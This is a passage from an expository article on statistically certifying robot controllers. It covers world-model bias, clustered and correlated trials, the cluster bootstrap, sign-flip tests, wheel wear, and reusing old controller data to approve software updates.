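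World models can also underrate controllers. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator, using eight controllers and 300 start states. The paper's own model was off by 2.8 points on average and never by more than 7, but a second model underrated the three best controllers by 12 to 18 points. The error can therefore depend on the controller. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a new controller may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the model.

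A world model could supply the simulated results for SureSim even if it is biased, because the paired trials correct its average bias for the controller being tested. SureSim suggests this as future work. The reduction in real trials would depend on how well the model predicts which trials fail.

### When 200 real trials are worth 50

Real trials remove the simulator's bias, but they are harder to keep independent. Suppose a tester runs 200 real crossings in ten sessions of 20, each on a different day. The robot fails four times, all on a day when the cleaners had just polished the floor. Treating the crossings as independent gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the failure probability. But the tester has seen only one day with a freshly polished floor and doesn't know how often such days occur.

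Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation r. It is 0 if crossings on the same day are no more alike than crossings on different days, and 1 if every crossing on a day has the same outcome. With m crossings per session, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The standard estimate of r from these ten sessions is 0.16, so the 200 crossings carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. One failure in 50 gives an upper bound of 9.1%, twice the original figure.

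The estimate of r is uncertain with only ten sessions. To get a guarantee, a tester can treat each session as one data point, with the share of failed crossings as its cost. The DKW bound on the average cost is then 41%. Even ten sessions without a failure couldn't bring the bound below 26%, because a robot that fails every crossing on a quarter of all days could still have ten good days in a row.

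Running more crossings per session would barely help. Spreading them over more sessions would be much better. If the sessions are independent, 59 sessions with one successful crossing each would show that the failure probability is at most 5%.

### Resampling whole clusters

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new data set from the original with replacement and recalculates the result. If trials come in clusters, the bootstrap has to draw whole clusters. For the ten sessions, resampling individual crossings gives an upper limit of 3.5%, and resampling whole sessions gives 6%.

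Choosing the wrong unit can make intervals much too narrow. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a learned robot model, found that treating repeated training runs as separate data made intervals 1.42 times narrower on average, about the same narrowing as doubling the amount of data.

The right unit to resample depends on what the conclusion is about, and a conclusion about new tasks requires resampling whole tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) ran controllers three times from each start state and kept the three results together when resampling. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) first resampled 200 combinations of task and start state, then its ten whole tasks. The intervals widened and one small effect was no longer significant, but six larger ones remained significant.

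Repeated tasks can also make a benchmark look larger than it is. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents controlling a simulated robot arm in 120 trials, with three versions of each of 40 tasks. Each task has a hidden difficulty, such as an object with an unexpected centre of mass, so an agent that misunderstands one version may well fail the others. The best agent succeeded at the first attempt in 50% of trials. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 41% to 59% if all 120 trials count as independent or, more cautiously, 35% to 65% if only the 40 tasks do.

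The cluster bootstrap doesn't provide a guarantee. It can't produce failures that the test didn't contain, so ten sessions without a failure would give an upper limit of 0% on the failure rate. *SayDo* (2026), a robot-safety benchmark with eleven tasks, warns that the bootstrap also tends to overstate precision when there are few clusters.

SayDo adds an exact sign-flip test for comparing two conditions. The tester calculates the difference between them for each task. If the conditions are equivalent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A computer tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average difference at least as large as the observed one. With eleven tasks there are 2,048 combinations, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.001. With four clusters it is 0.125, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

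### Wear and software updates

A robot can also change during and after the test. Suppose wear on the wheels raises the hall robot's failure probability steadily from 1% to 3% over 200 crossings. The average is 2%, so the test will probably produce about four failures and a bound of 4.5%. If the wear continues at the same rate, the true failure probability will pass 4.5% about 150 crossings later. The tester can compare early and late trials, but four failures are too few to reveal anything but a drastic change. It is more reliable to set a maintenance limit, with the owner either certifying the robot with wheels at the end of their permitted life or adding a κ for the wear expected before the next service.

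A software update changes the controller, so trials of the old version no longer certify it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) reuses data from the controller already in service instead of requiring a completely new real test. Its method, Dejavu, trains the update in simulation and estimates its real cost from the old controller's runs. It weights the cost at each step by how much more or less likely the new controller was than the old one to choose the actions taken up to that point. A betting bound on the weighted costs determines whether the update may replace the old controller.

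The simulator's quality doesn't affect this guarantee, but a poor simulator produces updates that need more real data to pass the test, or never pass. Dejavu also divides the permitted error among an unlimited sequence of tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe update stays below a fixed limit. It uses the same basic shares, δ/(j(j + 1)), as the correction for repeated training attempts, but when a test approves an update, later tests can reuse that test's share.

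The method works best for small updates. If the new controller is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 successive actions, the final weight is about 131. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights, but reducing a weight to the cap lowers the estimated cost and can make an unsafe update look safe. Both controllers must choose their actions at random, with known probabilities, and the old one must already be safe. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's surroundings and hardware stay the same, so it doesn't cover a robot whose wheels have worn.
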